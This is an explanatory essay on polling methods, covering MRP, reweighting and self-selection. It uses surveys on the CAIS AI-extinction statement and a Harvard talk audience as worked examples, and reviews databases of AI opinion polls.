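This works when there are few cells and many respondents. Rethink Priorities had 2,407 respondents for its June 2023 poll on the CAIS statement and wanted to adjust for age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. Even without income and party, six age brackets, five levels of education, four racial groups, two sexes and 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.) make 12,240 cells, about five times the number of respondents, so most cells would be empty.

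Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) gets around this by borrowing information. A regression model uses the whole sample to estimate how each trait is related to agreement, and then predicts agreement in every cell, including the empty ones. Where a group has few respondents, the model relies mostly on what it has learned from similar people elsewhere. Roughly:

**weight on a group's own answers = n / (n + σ²/τ²)**

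Here n is the number of respondents in the group, σ² is the variance of individual answers, and τ² measures how far groups' true averages differ from the model's predictions. If about 60% of people agree, σ² is 0.24. If groups typically differ from their predictions by 5 percentage points, τ² is 0.0025, and σ²/τ² is 96.

A sample of this size would contain about four people from Wyoming. If three of them agreed, the state's raw figure would be 75%, but that figure would get a weight of only 4%. The other 96% would go to a prediction based on similar people in other states. If that prediction were 60%, the estimate for Wyoming would be 60.6%. In a state with 96 respondents, the raw figure would get a weight of 50%.

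Rethink Priorities then combined the predictions using cell sizes from the American Community Survey. That survey doesn't record which party people support, so Rethink Priorities estimated each cell's party mix from a large 2020 election survey. This produced the published figure of 59% agreement.

An online poll can't reach the roughly 7% of American adults who never use the internet. Rethink Priorities couldn't adjust for internet use with MRP, so it repeated the analysis with ordinary weights that included internet use and got almost the same results. The poll still missed people who are entirely offline, but their rate of agreement would have to differ from everyone else's by about 70 percentage points to move the national figure by 5.

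All of these methods assume that, within each cell, the people who took part agree about as often as those who didn't. Rethink Priorities had good reason to expect this. Before opening the survey, people on Prolific saw only that it was "A survey about current attitudes", so their views on AI had little chance to influence whether they took it. A 45-year-old graduate who opens such a survey probably has similar views on AI to other 45-year-old graduates, but one who goes to an evening talk by Soares probably doesn't.

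### The limits of reweighting

In Pew's 2026 sample, the share more concerned than excited about AI was lowest among people aged 50 to 64, at 47%, and highest among those 65 and older, at 59%. Reweighting the sample by age can't move the overall figure outside that range, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component or higher than its highest. The figure would reach either limit only if the whole population belonged to that one age group.

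Youth alone can't explain why only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the CAIS statement. Rethink Priorities found that people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with it, but estimated that a majority of them still supported it. At least 10 points of the gap between the two polls must therefore come from something else, such as which young people go to Harvard, how the survey reached them, or a change in the ten months between the polls.

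Weighting on more traits widens the range of possible results. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) lists age, sex, education, race, region, religion, party, internet use, volunteering and 2024 vote, among others. Weighting matters because Pew's cumulative response rate is only 3%. Pew presumably includes volunteering because people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys, and it can do so because a government survey measures volunteering. No government survey measures how many people would go to a talk about human extinction, so pollsters have no such benchmark for weighting on that trait.

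The event form recorded only people's role or affiliation and how much they had heard about the subject. Weighting by role would hardly change the result, because Kestin and Soares found no significant difference on any question between the 25 attendees from academia and the other 64.

To bring agreement down from 93% to 70%, an analyst would have to count each of the six people who didn't agree about six times as heavily as each of the 83 who did. Those six people would then make up 30% of the weighted sample. Nothing on the form justifies a weight of six rather than two or ten. The correct weight is the unknown strength of self-selection, *k*, which is how many times more likely supporters were than other people to attend and answer. The analyst would therefore need to know how unusual the audience was before calculating the weight.

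Better background data can sometimes solve this problem. The Xbox survey of the 2012 election showed a misleading swing until the researchers adjusted for party and past vote as well as demographics. The equivalent data for the Harvard talk would be what each person who attended or stayed away thought about AI risk before hearing about the event.

### Testing the phrase "consistent with"

Kestin and Soares did not calculate a likelihood ratio for their suggestion that the result is "consistent with" a rise in how many people see AI risk as a priority. The method they used for the changes over the evening gives a ratio of about 2.8 million to 1 when applied to the 83 of 89 attendees who agreed and the 70% of voters who did. That ratio rules out only the idea that the attendees were a random sample from a population in which 70% agree, which nobody believes. A useful test has to compare a real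 rise with no rise, allowing for self-selection in both cases.

The case for a rise is stronger than the weak survey might suggest. By March 2026, AI systems could win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Kestin and Soares note was more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. Someone who found extinction fanciful in 2023 had good reason to reconsider. Harvard publicised the talk mainly to its Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a bookshop's mailing list. These people may have followed AI news closely and changed their minds more than the average voter did.

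The argument for self-selection is that the talk's title would have attracted a worried audience in any year, and that undecided people staying at home could account for most of the gap. National concern hardly changed over the same period, so a rise in concern may not explain any of the gap.

To compare the two explanations, suppose agreement among voters either stayed at 70% or rose to 80%, and that *k* has the same probability distribution in both cases. For example, *k* might have a median of 4 and a 95% chance of lying between 1 and 16, with its logarithm following a bell curve. For each explanation, we calculate the probability that exactly 83 of 89 people agree at each possible *k*, then average these probabilities, weighted by how likely each *k* is. The likelihood ratio is the average with a rise divided by the average without one.

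| Strength of self-selection | Likelihood ratio for a 10-point rise |
|---|---|
| None (*k* exactly 1) | 5,700 to 1 |
| *k* around 2 | 2.0 to 1 |
| *k* around 4 | 1.15 to 1 |
| *k* around 6 | 0.84 to 1 |

In the last three rows, the 95% range for *k* runs from a quarter of the central value to four times that value.

The event survey would be overwhelming evidence of a rise if opinion had no influence on who came, but it is almost no evidence when self-selection is moderate and uncertain. If *k* is around 4, someone who gave a 10-point rise a 20% chance beforehand should raise that to about 22%. If *k* is around 6, the survey is slight evidence against a rise, because we would then expect about 96% agreement at the event if 80% of voters agreed.

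YouGov's question about AI ending the human race is more informative. The share of Americans who were concerned was 46% in April 2023 and 45% just after the talk. Suppose a 10-point rise in agreement would normally come with a 10-point rise in concern, and allow 4 points of error for changes in the survey and 2 points for chance. YouGov's figures are then about 20 times as likely if agreement did not rise as if it rose by 10 points. If concern would have risen by only 5 points, the ratio falls to 2.4. These ratios depend on an untested link between concern and priority. They also apply to the public as a whole, so YouGov could have missed a rise among Harvard's neighbours.

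### How much self-selection would still be needed

A sensitivity analysis calculates what else would have to be true for each of several possible values of an unknown. The next table shows this for the change in agreement among voters, starting from the voter poll's 70% and assuming for now that measurement effects are zero.

| Rise among voters | Voters agreeing in March 2026 | Gap left to explain | *k* needed to reach 93% | Range of *k* allowing for chance | *k* over opponents if nobody undecided came |
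|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 70% | 23 points | 5.7 | 2.6–13 | 2.1 |
| 5 points | 75% | 18 points | 4.4 | 2.1–10 | 1.6 |
| 10 points | 80% | 13 points | 3.3 | 1.5–7.7 | 1.2 |
| 15 points | 85% | 8 points | 2.3 | 1.1–5.5 | 0.9 |

The last column compares supporters only with people who disagreed, assuming that the rise reduced the undecided and the opponents in the same proportion. After a 15-point rise, the absence of undecided people would by itself push the figure above 93%, so opponents would have to have been slightly more likely to come than supporters to bring it down to 93%.

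Even if support rose by 15 points, much more than the national surveys suggest, supporters would still have been more than twice as likely as everyone else to attend and answer. Any estimate of how much opinion changed therefore depends on an assumption about how unusual the audience was.

Near the top of the scale, a small measurement effect can substantially reduce the self-selection required. Suppose the lecture hall and the earlier questions on the form raised agreement by 5 points, so that self-selection had to raise it only to 88%. The four values of *k* would fall to 3.1, 2.4, 1.8 and 1.3. If opinion had not changed, those 5 points would reduce the required self-selection slightly more than a 10-point rise in agreement among voters would.

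The required *k* also depends on the starting point, which American polls in mid-2023 put anywhere from 55% to 70% agreement. *k* would have to be 7.2 if opinion rose 10 points from 55%, but only 5.7 if it stayed at 70%. The choice of baseline poll can therefore matter more than whether opinion rose by 10 points.

### Databases of AI polls

Election analysts combine polls from many organisations because the polls ask people much the same question about how they intend to vote. Researchers have also begun to collect polls on AI, but the questions in those polls vary far more.

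The review *What does the public think about AI* draws on AI SHARE, a database run by Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab. At launch it contained 1,872 survey questions from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. Its creators deal with differences in wording by labelling each question by technology, economic sector and topic. The labels help researchers find similar questions but don't convert the answers to a common scale.

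So far the review uses AI SHARE only to describe how people study opinion about AI. Of the questions, 88% are about what people know or believe, and 4% are about how they feel. Of 112 studies, 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments. A trend built from such a mixture could easily reflect a change in survey methods. The launch version also stops in 2023, the year of the voter poll, though the team is adding newer studies.

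*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a later article on the same project, names inconsistent questions and the shortage of long-running surveys among the main obstacles to measuring trends. It cites two British surveys that asked different questions. In August 2023, 25% of UK adults expected AI's impact to be negative overall, and in October, 48% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Treating both results as "negative views of AI" would suggest a rise of 23 points in two months, even though the questions differed and 58% of people in the August survey had chosen a neutral answer.

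*AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database from the research group Ready Research, sorts 1,785 questions from 50 countries into 37 groups by meaning. Three of these groups concern extinction.

| Group | Questions | Countries | Organisations | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction risk concern | 3 | 1 | 2 | 54% |
| AI extinction risk perception | 5 | 2 | 3 | 28.2% |
| Concern about AI extinction or catastrophic risk | 13 | 10 | 3 | 49.2% |

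Keeping these groups apart is sensible. If an analyst merged them, and one year's polls came from the 28.2% group and the next year's from the 54% group, the average would rise by about 26 points without anyone changing their mind. But sorting by meaning doesn't remove every difference. The database has two groups whose names mean the same thing: "General AI Regulation Support", with average agreement of 63%, and "Support For General AI Regulation", with 73%.

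Narrow groups also contain very little data. The 54% group has only three questions, each from a different date, and two organisations collected the results. A difference between those results could come from the date, but in at least one comparison the pollster also changed.

A more complex model could jointly estimate a separate effect for every question, pollster and date. Only questions that pollsters had asked more than once would provide information about change, because each one-off question adds an unknown effect as well as a result. The results for the CAIS statement from general US samples all date from June to October 2023, so pooling cannot extend that trend any later.
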